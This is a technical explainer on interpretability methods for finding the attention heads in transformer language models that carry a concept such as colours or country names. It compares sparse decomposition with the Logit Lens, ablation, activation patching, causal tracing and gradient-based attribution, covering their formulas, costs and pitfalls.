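# Locating the Attention Heads Tied to a Concept by Sparse Decomposition over Many Inputs

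## What attention heads write and what it means to locate a concept in them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Some of its components are attention heads, small parallel units that move information between the words of a text. A large model has hundreds or thousands of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, often want to know which few heads carry a given concept, such as colours, country names or French. One family of methods records what every head produces over many inputs, approximates those outputs with a few directions of known meaning, and ranks the heads by how well the approximation fits.

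For any of that to work, a researcher must be able to extract a single head's output from the model and examine it alone. This is possible because transformers combine the outputs of their heads by addition.

### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and finally scores every token in the vocabulary on how well it would fit next. Between these steps, the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feedforward network that processes each token position separately. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical mid-sized model, with vectors 4,096 numbers long and 32 layers of 32 heads each. That makes 1,024 heads, so eight heads are 0.8% of the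 total.

The now standard picture of this stack comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Heads and MLPs take their input from the stream and add their output back into it. In the notation of Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, the stream at one position after layer $l$ is

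$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

where $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, $H$ is the number of heads in the layer, and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP. In some models the MLP takes its input after the heads have added theirs; in others, such as the Pythia models, both start from the same stream. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) treats the two designs together, since the update is a sum either way.

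To produce $a_{l,h}$, a head multiplies the stream at the current position and each earlier one by a value matrix, which gives a short vector per position (128 numbers in Mistral 7B). It averages these vectors using its attention weights, which set how much each position contributes. An output matrix then expands the average to the stream's full 4,096 numbers. "Head output" here means this expanded vector, which has the right length to be compared with other vectors in the stream. Because the output matrix expands only 128 numbers, all of a head's possible outputs lie in a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional space.

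Textbook descriptions of attention hide the sum. They join the short vectors of all the heads end to end and multiply the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and for two heads the algebra is just

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_1 & W_2 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \end{bmatrix} = W_1 z_1 + W_2 z_2$$

so the two descriptions give identical numbers. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) relies on the same split. No approximation enters at this point, and studying one head's contribution at a time is legitimate bookkeeping. The independence has a limit, though. Heads in the same layer run without seeing each other's results, but a head in layer 20 works on a stream that already contains everything the heads and MLPs of layers 1 to 19 have added. Change an early head and the later ones change too.

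### Concepts as directions

At the end of the stack the model multiplies the final stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. The score of a token, called its logit, is the dot product of its row with the stream. Since the stream is a sum, the score is a sum as well. Writing $u_t$ for the row of token $t$, and $r_0$ for the vector the model started from,

$$u_t \cdot r_L = u_t \cdot r_0 + \sum_{l,h} u_t \cdot a_{l,h} + \sum_l u_t \cdot m_l$$

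and the term $u_t \cdot a_{l,h}$ is what one head adds directly to the score of "red", or of any other token. Two cautions apply, both of which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Models normalise the stream, and that step is linear only as long as one holds the scaling factor constant. And adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so a head that gives "red" two extra points has promoted "red" only if it gave other tokens less.

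The rows of the unembedding matrix are in the same space as the head outputs, so a head output that points along the row for "red" pushes the model towards "red". A concept such as colours can then be represented by the rows for "red", "blue", "green" and so on. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) stacks one head's outputs over $n$ samples into a matrix with $n$ rows, then measures how much of that matrix a few unembedding rows can reconstruct. It chooses these rows with SOMP, a greedy algorithm that picks the same few directions for all the samples at once. Su and colleagues also take directions from features that a second, small network has learned, or from the difference between average activations on two sets of texts.

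*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version is false. Days of the week and months of the year, for example, form circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Basile and colleagues still found a head for months in Mistral 7B using a method built on straight directions. The top five directions for this head, number 14 in layer 25, were December, July, April, October and February. The findings are compatible because a circle lies in a plane, and several directions together can cover a plane. However, such a decomposition will miss the order of the months around the circle.

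The weak version, by contrast, is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can count as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, location, feature and dataset. They recount an experiment that shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained linear classifiers on the internal states of a small model of the board game Othello. The classifiers reached 62–75% accuracy at telling black stones from white, but 99% at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's. The first test had missed information that the model held in another form. Likewise, a head that matches no colour word may still hold colour information in some other form. This is most likely in early layers, whose outputs feed later layers long before they reach the unembedding matrix.

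### Taking a head away

Observing what a head writes does not show whether the model uses it. Researchers test this with ablation, which replaces the head's output and measures how the model's answers change. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averages over 20,000 samples and computes a separate mean for each token position. A third option takes the replacement from a run on a different input, which is the basis of activation patching.

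A head's output can be split into its average and its deviation from that average, and only the deviation carries information about the particular input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation keeps the average. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) illustrates why this matters with a head that adds a constant 100 to the stream whatever the text. Later layers rely on the 100, so setting it to zero severely disrupts the model, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the head was processing something. Mean ablation showed that the first-layer heads in the paper's model matter little, since the squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002 and was still tiny.

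Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a dataset. If every text in the dataset is about colours, that average may already contain most of the head's colour signal, so the ablation leaves the signal in place. The average should come from a broader set of texts.

The idea that few heads matter also comes from ablation. In 2019 two groups removed heads from trained models to see how many were unnecessary. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, attached a gate to each of the 48 encoder heads of an English–Russian translation model and trained the gates to close where possible. Closing 38 of them lowered BLEU, the usual measure of overlap with a reference translation, by 0.15 points. The heads that stayed open longest had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object. But the encoder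 kept training while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could have learned functions that the closed heads had performed.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads without retraining the model by replacing them with zeros, a technique that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits them with introducing. Of 96 encoder heads in a translation model, only 8 changed the BLEU score significantly when removed alone, and 4 of those 8 removals improved it. Removing many heads together did more damage. The translation model tolerated losing about 20% of its heads, and BERT, used here for text classification, about 40%, before performance fell sharply. Both papers measured performance on a whole task. Their results make it plausible that heads contribute very unequally, but don't show that a single concept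 is located in a few heads.

### Direct and indirect effects

A head can influence the answer along two routes. Its output travels down the stream to the unembedding matrix, and it also changes what later heads and MLPs compute. *Successor Heads* (2023) turns this into a recipe:

- For the direct effect, run the model normally, and at the very end subtract the head's output and add the ablated version. Later layers never notice.
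- For the indirect effect, ablate the head where it sits, let later layers react, and swap its original output back in at the end.
- For the total effect, ablate the head where it sits and leave it that way.

Ordinary ablation measures a head's total effect, which can be much smaller than its direct effect. In a worked case from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measures this compensation by summing the changes in the direct effects of all downstream layers, over 1,209 factual prompts. A small drop after ablating a candidate colour head therefore does not prove that the head had no direct effect. Ablation can also overstate a head's importance if it gives later layers unusual input that makes them malfunction.

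### What "responsible for colours" can mean

The claim that an attention head is responsible for colours might mean that its output resembles colour words, that the model's use of colour words depends on it, or that it does little besides handle colours. People often conflate these meanings, but any one can be true without the others.

One can measure resemblance without intervening on the model, by running it over many inputs, recording the head's outputs, and calculating what share of them the colour directions account for. This share means little without comparison to the shares for other heads and for unrelated word lists of the same length, because adding directions never makes a least-squares fit worse. The share also doesn't measure the size of the output, so a head can be 80% colour and still write a vector too small to change any answer. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish a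 feature that an observer can decode from a feature that the model uses.

Testing whether the model depends on a head, or on the selected set, means ablating it and counting how often the model still gets colour words right on inputs not used in the selection. The test also needs a control, since removing any eight heads does some harm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the damage with that from a random set of the same size and mix of component types. Basile and colleagues use ten random sets as controls, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. A head can pass this test but fail the first if, for example, it finds the noun in question and passes its position along. Such a head may be indispensable for colour answers while writing nothing that looks like a colour.

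Showing that heads are specific to a concept requires measuring how the same intervention affects everything else. Basile and colleagues flipped the sign of selected heads in Mistral 7B and tested the model on trivia questions. Flipping is harsher than removal because the head then pushes the opposite way. Flipping eight or more heads chosen for their fit to country names clearly hurt performance on questions with a country as the answer, and hurt performance on other questions less. Flipping heads chosen by the Logit Lens, which reads a vector by multiplying it with the unembedding matrix, hurt performance on both groups equally. This suggests that the model depended on those heads to answer questions, but that they had no special connection to countries.

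Researchers disagree about how common task-specific heads are. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) define a task-specific head as one whose removal badly hurts its task but has little effect on unrelated tasks. In Llama and Qwen models, they found sets of five heads whose removal cut performance on the target task by up to 60% and left other tasks largely intact. They also found "universal" heads whose removal damages many tasks. The task-specific heads were necessary but far from sufficient, since the model did poorly when the researchers kept those heads and removed most of the others.

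Li and Subramani found much less modularity across six tasks and five models. For each task, they extracted a circuit, a subset of heads and MLPs that appears to carry it out, and compared the effect of ablating that circuit with the effect of ablating another task's. With one extraction method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's; with a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. The conflict with Bair and colleagues is probably due in part to what each group removed. Bair's group removed only heads, while the circuits with the 0.7-point gap relied heavily on MLPs, which made up 93.5% and 98.5% of them in the two Gemma 2 models.

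## Single-example attribution and causal tracing

Sparse decomposition over many inputs has two groups of older alternatives. The Logit Lens and direct logit attribution describe what a head writes, usually on one prompt. Activation patching and causal tracing change what it writes and measure the effect on the answer. Researchers have averaged interventions over large sets of prompts since at least 2022, so the number of examples does not reliably separate sparse decomposition from the older methods.

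### Reading one head on one prompt

The Logit Lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who multiplied GPT-2's residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. The same operation works on the output of a single head. For one prompt and one token position, we compute $u_t \cdot a_{l,h}$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary and list the tokens with the highest values. A list that begins "red", "blue", "green" suggests that the head is writing colours, at least on this prompt.

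Basile and colleagues observe that applying the Logit Lens amounts to one step of matching pursuit, the single-example precursor of SOMP. Matching pursuit picks the direction that best fits a vector, subtracts it, and repeats the search on what remains. The Logit Lens doesn't subtract, so the second token on its list is the next-best fit to the same part of the output, often a near-duplicate of the first, rather than a separate component.

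The Logit Lens itself may also be unreliable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it failed to give plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT Neo. Even where it appears to work, a feature's direction may change from one layer to the next. Those tests used the whole residual stream, but the problem should also affect heads, and should be worst in early layers.

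Direct logit attribution narrows the reading to the tokens that decide the answer. If the right answer is "yellow" and the main wrong one is "red", the head's score is

$$(u_{\text{yellow}} - u_{\text{red}}) \cdot a_{l,h}$$

and the subtraction removes anything that raises both logits equally. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used such scores to find out why a model that had to predict letters so often got A wrong. Three heads pushed the wrong way on the difficult samples. One of them, head 10.10, pushed much harder than the others, and it pushed towards Q.

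Attribution scores are more convincing when an ablation supports them. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applied direct logit attribution to a model that fills in Sudoku-style grids. Certain heads lowered the logits of digits already present in a particular group of rows or columns. Mean ablation of the head for columns 4 to 6 then shifted the logits it was expected to affect by 1.43 and those in a control set by only −0.17.

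Without that check, direct logit attribution can be very misleading. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) identified heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads have written. Suppose an early head adds two to the logit for "red" and a later head subtracts it. Direct logit attribution gives the early head a large positive score and the later head a large negative one, although together they have no effect on the answer. Ablating the early head would have no effect either, because the later head would have nothing to remove.

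### Patching one head

Activation patching needs two prompts. Take "The colour of a ripe banana is" as the clean prompt $x$ and "The colour of a ripe tomato is" as the corrupted prompt $x'$, and let $Y$ be the logit of "yellow" minus the logit of "red". Run the model on $x'$ and save the output of head $h$. Then run it on $x$, overwrite that one head's output with the saved one, and let the later layers react. In the form that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, give it, the effect is

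$$S(h, x, x') = Y\big(x,\ a_h(x')\big) - Y\big(x,\ a_h(x)\big)$$

where the second term is just the ordinary clean run. A strongly negative value means that the head was carrying something that told the banana from the tomato.

In causal mediation analysis, the statistical framework behind the formula, $S$ is called the indirect effect because it measures the effect of swapping the prompt that travels through the head. This can be confusing, because in the terms used for ablation, $S$ is the head's total effect, which includes how later layers react to the swap. The technique also has several names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list "interchange intervention" and "causal tracing" as synonyms. Below, causal tracing means only the noise-based procedure that made the term popular.

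The choice of prompts determines which heads the experiment can find. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains this with a standard test case, indirect object identification. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the correct next word is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag instead. Both prompts call for a name, so any head that makes the model produce a name at all behaves the same way in both, and swapping its output changes nothing.

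The banana and tomato prompts both have colours as answers, so patching between them will find heads that favour yellow over red but miss heads that make the model output a colour word in the first place. This is a serious problem for someone looking for colour heads. Finding the missed heads requires a corrupted prompt whose answer isn't a colour, such as "The shape of a ripe banana is".

The results also depend on which run the activation is copied from. Suppose either of two heads can supply the colour on its own. Copying the clean output of one head into the corrupted run restores the answer, so this test identifies both heads. Copying a corrupted output into the clean run leaves the answer unchanged, because the other head still supplies the colour, so this test identifies neither. If the answer needs both heads, the results are reversed. Nanda treats restoration as the stronger evidence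 because it shows that one activation is enough to restore the answer.

Logit differences can overstate how much of a behaviour a patch recovers. In the John and Mary example, the difference ranges from a negative value to a positive value of the same size, so a patch that merely set all the logits to zero would give a difference of zero and seem to recover half of the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus in the literature on which metric and corruption method to use.

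### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a model recalls a fact. They replaced the corrupted prompt with noise and ran GPT-2 XL three times per fact:

- In the clean run, the model gets a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save every internal state.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors.
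- In the restored run, the noise stays, but they put one saved state back in its place and let the rest of the computation continue.

With $P$ for the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the clean run and $P_*$ for its probability under noise, the two quantities of interest are

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{IE} = P_{*,\ \text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Here $h$ is the restored state, which need not be a head. TE measures the total damage from the noise, and IE measures how much restoring $h$ reduces it.

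Meng and colleagues averaged these results over 1,000 facts that the model knew, with ten draws of noise for each. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring the full stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 percentage points on average. Noise with a third of the standard deviation did too little damage to repair.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" restored the attention or MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single layer had a negligible effect. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer, so each attention window restored 250 heads together and did not isolate any one of them. At the subject's last token, the best window of MLPs raised the probability of the correct answer by 6.6 percentage points, while attention raised it by 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the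 prompt, with a peak around layer 32 of 48. The method could be applied head by head, but if restoring all 25 heads in a layer barely changes the answer, the effect of a single head may be very hard to detect, at least for factual recall.

### Function-vector heads

The best-known procedure for ranking individual heads by average causal effect comes from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. It concerns in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in the prompt, such as "hot: cold, big: small, up:". The researchers first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task $t$, which gives $\bar a_h^{\,t}$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer revealed the task, and measured how far the average output of one head restored the right answer $y$:

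$$\text{CIE}(h, \tilde p) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\ a_h \leftarrow \bar a_h^{\,t}\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde p\big)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt. The mean of this over prompts and tasks is the head's average indirect effect.

The function vector is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs. The selected heads are the top 10 of 448 in GPT-J and the top 20 of 1,024 in Llama 2 7B. Adding the vector to GPT-J's residual stream raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompts contained no examples.

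The original score averages over all tasks, so it favours heads that carry information about which task to perform, whatever the task, rather than heads specific to a concept such as colours. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) kept this general form and scored heads over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) is closer to locating a concept, since it ranks the heads of image-and-text models separately for each visual relation. Performance peaked with 6 to 12 heads and declined as weaker ones were added. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) targets part-of-speech labelling and patches each of its 1,000 shuffled prompts from that prompt's unshuffled version instead of from an average.

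A recent variant selects heads without an intervention. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their average output on a task differs from their average output on general text. Subtracting the general-text average is necessary because some heads write large vectors whatever the task. Ranking by the size of the raw average agreed on only five or six heads out of ten, and the vectors built from that ranking failed completely on the task of naming capitals.

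### What it costs to score every head

Patching requires a separate run for each head on each pair of prompts. For a model with 1,024 heads and 500 pairs, that is 512,000 patched runs, plus 1,000 ordinary ones to save the corrupted outputs and measure the clean baseline. Recording the outputs of all heads on 500 inputs takes 500 runs, because each run produces all 1,024 outputs. Storing one vector per head per input at 16-bit precision takes about 4.2 gigabytes, or 0.13 gigabytes if the vectors are saved before the output matrix expands them.

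The recordings can also be reused. Someone who has looked for colours can look for country names in the same files, as long as the inputs suit both, whereas patching needs new pairs and another half a million runs. The decomposition takes some computing but doesn't require running the model. Exhaustive patching for one concept is inconvenient on short prompts and a mid-sized model, and it becomes a serious obstacle for dozens of concepts or for Llama 2 70B, which has 5,120 heads.

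Nanda's attribution patching avoids most of the runs by treating the model as a straight line near the input. The predicted effect of a patch is the change in the head's output times the slope of the metric:

$$\hat S(h, x, x') = \big(a_h(x') - a_h(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_h}\bigg|_{x}$$

Two forward passes give the outputs, and one backward pass, the operation used in training to compute gradients, gives the slopes for all heads at once. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so each pair takes about as much as four forward passes. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold reduction in compute for GPT-2 XL, assuming a separate patch for each of 1,200 heads at each of 100 token positions. With one patch per head across all positions, the reduction for 1,024 heads is about 256-fold.

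*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies attribution patching to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Its method, edge attribution patching (EAP), takes the slope at the receiving component's input. EAP is useful for tracing circuits because even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

A later version averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call it EAP-IG, after the integrated gradients method that inspired it. They blend the token vectors of the prompts in $m$ steps and score the edge from $u$ to $v$ as

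$$(z_u' - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

where $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $z$ and $z'$ are the prompts' token vectors, $z_v$ is the input of $v$, and $L$ is a loss such as the negative of $Y$. They found five steps sufficient. Counting a backward pass as two forward ones, the bill for 500 inputs or pairs comes to:

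| Method | Runs | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Recording all head outputs | 500 forward | 500 |
| Attribution patching or EAP | 1,000 forward, 500 backward | 2,000 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 3,000 forward, 2,500 backward | 8,000 |
| Patching each of 1,024 heads | 513,000 forward | 513,000 |

### What the gradient methods lose

The linear approximation is fairly accurate for whole head outputs. Nanda compared predicted and true patching effects on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, and they matched well for heads but badly for the residual stream, where a patch replaces far more at once. The approximation is less accurate for edges. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found that the predictions explained only 27% of the variance in true effects and were about twice as large as the true effects.

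Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, traced missed components to two causes. One is saturation. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes to the vectors that set its attention weights have almost no effect, so the slope is close to zero even if the full patch would redirect the head. The other is cancellation. If a head's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimate far too small. This is not rare, because later layers often compensate for a head. Averaging over many pairs helps because the cancellation tends to depend on the pair.

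EAP also fails when the slope is zero. This happens when the metric is KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the normal ones. The divergence is at its minimum in the unpatched run, so every edge scores zero. EAP-IG avoids this problem by taking slopes at blended inputs.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with true patching scores, higher than that of EAP scores. EAP-IG ranked the top 50 or so edges more accurately than EAP did, but not the edges overall. On the John and Mary task, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from true patching soon passed 80%.

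Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute part of the problem to how EAP-IG averages slopes. It gives them all equal weight, even though an activation may change mostly in one step. Their replacement, CEAP, multiplies each slope by how far the activation moves in that step, and takes about the same amount of computation. They prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches in the same order as true patching, which EAP-IG does not guarantee.

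Gradient scores can still serve as a filter. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components by gradient and then patching the top candidates. For 20 heads and 500 pairs, that takes 10,000 runs. False positives do little harm because patching exposes them, but a head that the filter misses is never patched. Sparse decomposition has the same weakness as a filter, since it misses a head that supports colour answers without writing anything like a colour.

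### Two independent choices

Researchers choose how many inputs to use and whether to describe a head's output or intervene on it. These two choices are independent. Gradient methods belong with the interventions because they estimate the effect of a patch.

| | Describe the output | Intervene, or estimate an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **One input or pair** | Logit Lens on a head output; direct logit attribution | Activation patching, attribution patching or causal tracing on one case |
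| **Many inputs or pairs** | Average logit of the concept's words; average output minus a baseline; sparse decomposition | Causal tracing averaged over 1,000 facts; function-vector heads; EAP and EAP-IG averaged over a dataset |

Sparse decomposition and averaged causal tracing both use many inputs, but they measure different things. Pooling inputs does not explain the advantage of sparse decomposition over the Logit Lens either. In the country-name experiment, Basile and colleagues chose the unspecific Logit Lens heads by the average logit that each head gave to country words across the training questions. Since both rankings drew on many inputs, the better specificity of the SOMP heads must have another cause. Most likely, it comes from measuring what share of a head's output the country directions explain instead of how strongly the head pushes towards them.

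### What one example can establish

For a fixed pair of prompts, activation patching measures exactly how much the logit difference changes when a researcher replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on the other. The measurement has no sampling error and requires no theory of how the model represents colours. It may be all a researcher needs to explain why a model gave one particular wrong answer. A single case can also refute a general claim, such as the claim that a head never affects colour words.

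Tracing a single example cannot show what a head does on other inputs. Several of the individual facts that Meng and colleagues traced depart from the average pattern. When GPT-2 XL recalls who developed NTFS, the decisive computation happens at the last letter of the name. For Windows Media Player, it happens at the first word, "Windows", and the last word hardly matters. Tracing only one of these facts would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. Méloux and colleagues also found that the size of effects varies widely between inputs.

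A single example also cannot show why a head had its effect. Suppose patching one head turns "yellow" into "red" on the banana prompt. The head might handle colours, handle fruit, or copy the noun to the end of the sentence for other components to use. All three explanations predict the same result, and telling them apart requires other prompts, such as ones about yellow cars and the taste of bananas. Nanda holds that any input activates many circuits at once and that a good pair of prompts isolates one difference between them, so patching works well for studying a specific case but poorly for studying general behaviour.

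Averaging over prompts can also hide a head's effect. A head that matters only for "crimson" will score close to zero over 500 prompts about many colours. If a head raises the right answer's score by one point on half the prompts and lowers it by one point on the other half, its average effect will be exactly zero. To avoid this cancellation, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each effect in their gradient estimates before averaging.

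## Choosing the inputs, the token positions and the word list

Sparse decomposition starts from one matrix per head, with a row for each input and a column for each dimension of the residual stream. Before decomposing these matrices, the researcher chooses the inputs, the token positions at which to read the heads, and the word list. Changing any of these can change which heads rank highest.

### Inputs that make the concept vary

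The simplest design uses only inputs that carry the concept, such as 500 questions whose answers are all colours. A head that separates red from blue will write different things for different questions. Subtracting the mean before decomposing would erase a head that writes the same general colour signal for every question. Mean ablation on such inputs misses that head for the same reason.

Basile and colleagues instead used a broad set of trivia questions, in which country names make up only a little over 6% of the answers in the test split. A dataset this broad gives a rare concept little weight. If a head writes pure country directions when the answer is a country, and something unrelated of the same size otherwise, country words will explain about 6% of its output. A head for which they explain 20% of the output on every question will rank higher, even though the first head is the one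 that responds to the concept.

Broad data still seems a reasonable default. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, studied models that match images with text and found that the main directions of a head's output on ImageNet, a large general image collection, also captured its specialised behaviour on other image datasets. For a rare concept, the researcher can add inputs that contain it until it appears in, say, half of the rows.

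A third design pairs a positive set of inputs with a negative set, for example questions about the colour of fruit and questions about its shape. If colour words explain as much of a head's output on the shape questions as on the colour questions, the head is not responding to the request for a colour. Some methods, including one that turns head outputs into discrete codes, need both sets.

Contrasting sets may differ in some other way, even in their first word, which the researcher then mistakes for the concept. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) examined heads that attend strongly to the first token of the prompt. In Qwen, where this token varies between prompts, its identity explained 91% and 86% of the variance along the main output direction of two heads in layer 5. If every colour prompt began with "Which" and every other prompt with "Who",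 those heads could look like colour heads. Llama and Mistral put the same special start token before every prompt, so the equivalent heads write nearly the same vector each time. This avoids the confusion but leaves a large constant in the matrix.

The surrounding text also affects which heads appear important. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) split problems into smaller questions and mapped which heads mattered for each type. The maps changed noticeably when the prompt left out the main question. Selection should therefore use the same prompt format as the later test.

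### Separate data for selection and testing

When a researcher picks eight heads out of 1,024, some will rank high partly because of quirks in the chosen inputs. Testing them on the same inputs would make them look better than they are. Basile and colleagues therefore computed their head matrices from training questions and tested the selected heads on different questions. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) likewise used separate blocks of conversation to choose heads and to test them.

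Choosing the number of heads as well requires a third set of inputs. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) looked for heads that determine which panel of an image the model turns to next. The study ranked the heads on one set of image pairs, chose how many to keep on a second, validation set, and reported results on a third, held-out set. Keeping 64 heads worked best. Replacing the outputs of those heads changed the next panel in 44% of the validation cases and 61.9% of the held-out cases, compared with 0.0% for random heads. The gap between the two sets suggests that they differed in difficulty, so a difference of a few points between two ways of selecting heads would be weak evidence that one is better.

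Error bars can also be too narrow. *Counting on Thinking* kept the selected heads fixed when it resampled the data, so its uncertainty estimates leave out the uncertainty from selecting the heads. Including it would require repeating the selection in every resample.

### Which tokens to read

In some models, the architecture determines which token position to use. CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space, builds its representation of an image from one extra position called the class token. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) read the heads only at that position, because head outputs at other positions have no direct effect on the representation.

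The closest equivalent in a language model is the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of the answer. A head contributes directly to that prediction only at this token, so it is the natural choice for finding heads that produce colour words.

Basile and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of the prompt or, in models that also take images, over the image patches (small squares of the image that the model treats like tokens). Averaging doesn't require knowing in advance where the concept appears, and it can catch heads that write about countries while the model is still processing the question. However, it doesn't measure how strongly a head pushes the model towards the answer, and it can hide a strong signal at a single token.

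Suppose that, on a 20-token prompt, a head writes a colour vector of length 10 at one token and one fixed vector of length 1, at right angles to the colour, at each of the other 19. If the squared lengths are summed over the tokens, colour makes up 100/119, or 84%, of the total. If the vectors are averaged first, the colour part has length 10/20 = 0.5 and the other part 19/20 = 0.95, so colour makes up only 22% of the squared length. If the 19 small vectors had pointed in unrelated directions, they would have largely cancelled in the average, and colour's share would have stayed near 84%. Averaging therefore gives more weight to whatever a head writes consistently. It also removes a signal that is positive at one token and equally negative at another.

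Fixed instructions are a common source of such consistent output. Basile and colleagues' trivia prompts open with an instruction to answer in one to three words without explanation. In this kind of model, later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so a head's outputs over the instruction are identical for every question. Averaging over the whole prompt therefore adds a nearly constant vector to every row. Averaging over only the question's tokens avoids most of this.

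Studies that compared token positions found that the choice can change which heads look important. *For What Reason?* (2026) trained a classifier on each head's activations to tell "able" from "unable" in sentences joined by "so" or "yet". At the joining word, the best heads were mostly in layers 8 to 16. At the final token, most heads after layer 11 did well, which makes it much harder to single out a few. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) gives an example from safety research in which models encode a request's harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the last token of the text that follows it. A researcher who read only one position could miss the other concept.

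The choice of token positions within the model's answer seems to matter less. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) selected heads using different answer tokens and masked the top 30. Masking did the most damage when the heads were selected by averaging over the most meaningful tokens, but using the last token, the first meaningful token or the whole answer showed similar trends. The paper selected heads with a classifier, so these results are only indirect evidence for sparse decomposition.

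### Where the words come from

The word list defines the concept, so small changes to the list can change the concept. Basile and colleagues found a head in Mistral 7B whose top directions were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". A list of country names will favour this head if it also contains "French" and "German", but may not otherwise. Words with several meanings, such as "orange" or "Turkey", cause a similar but milder problem.

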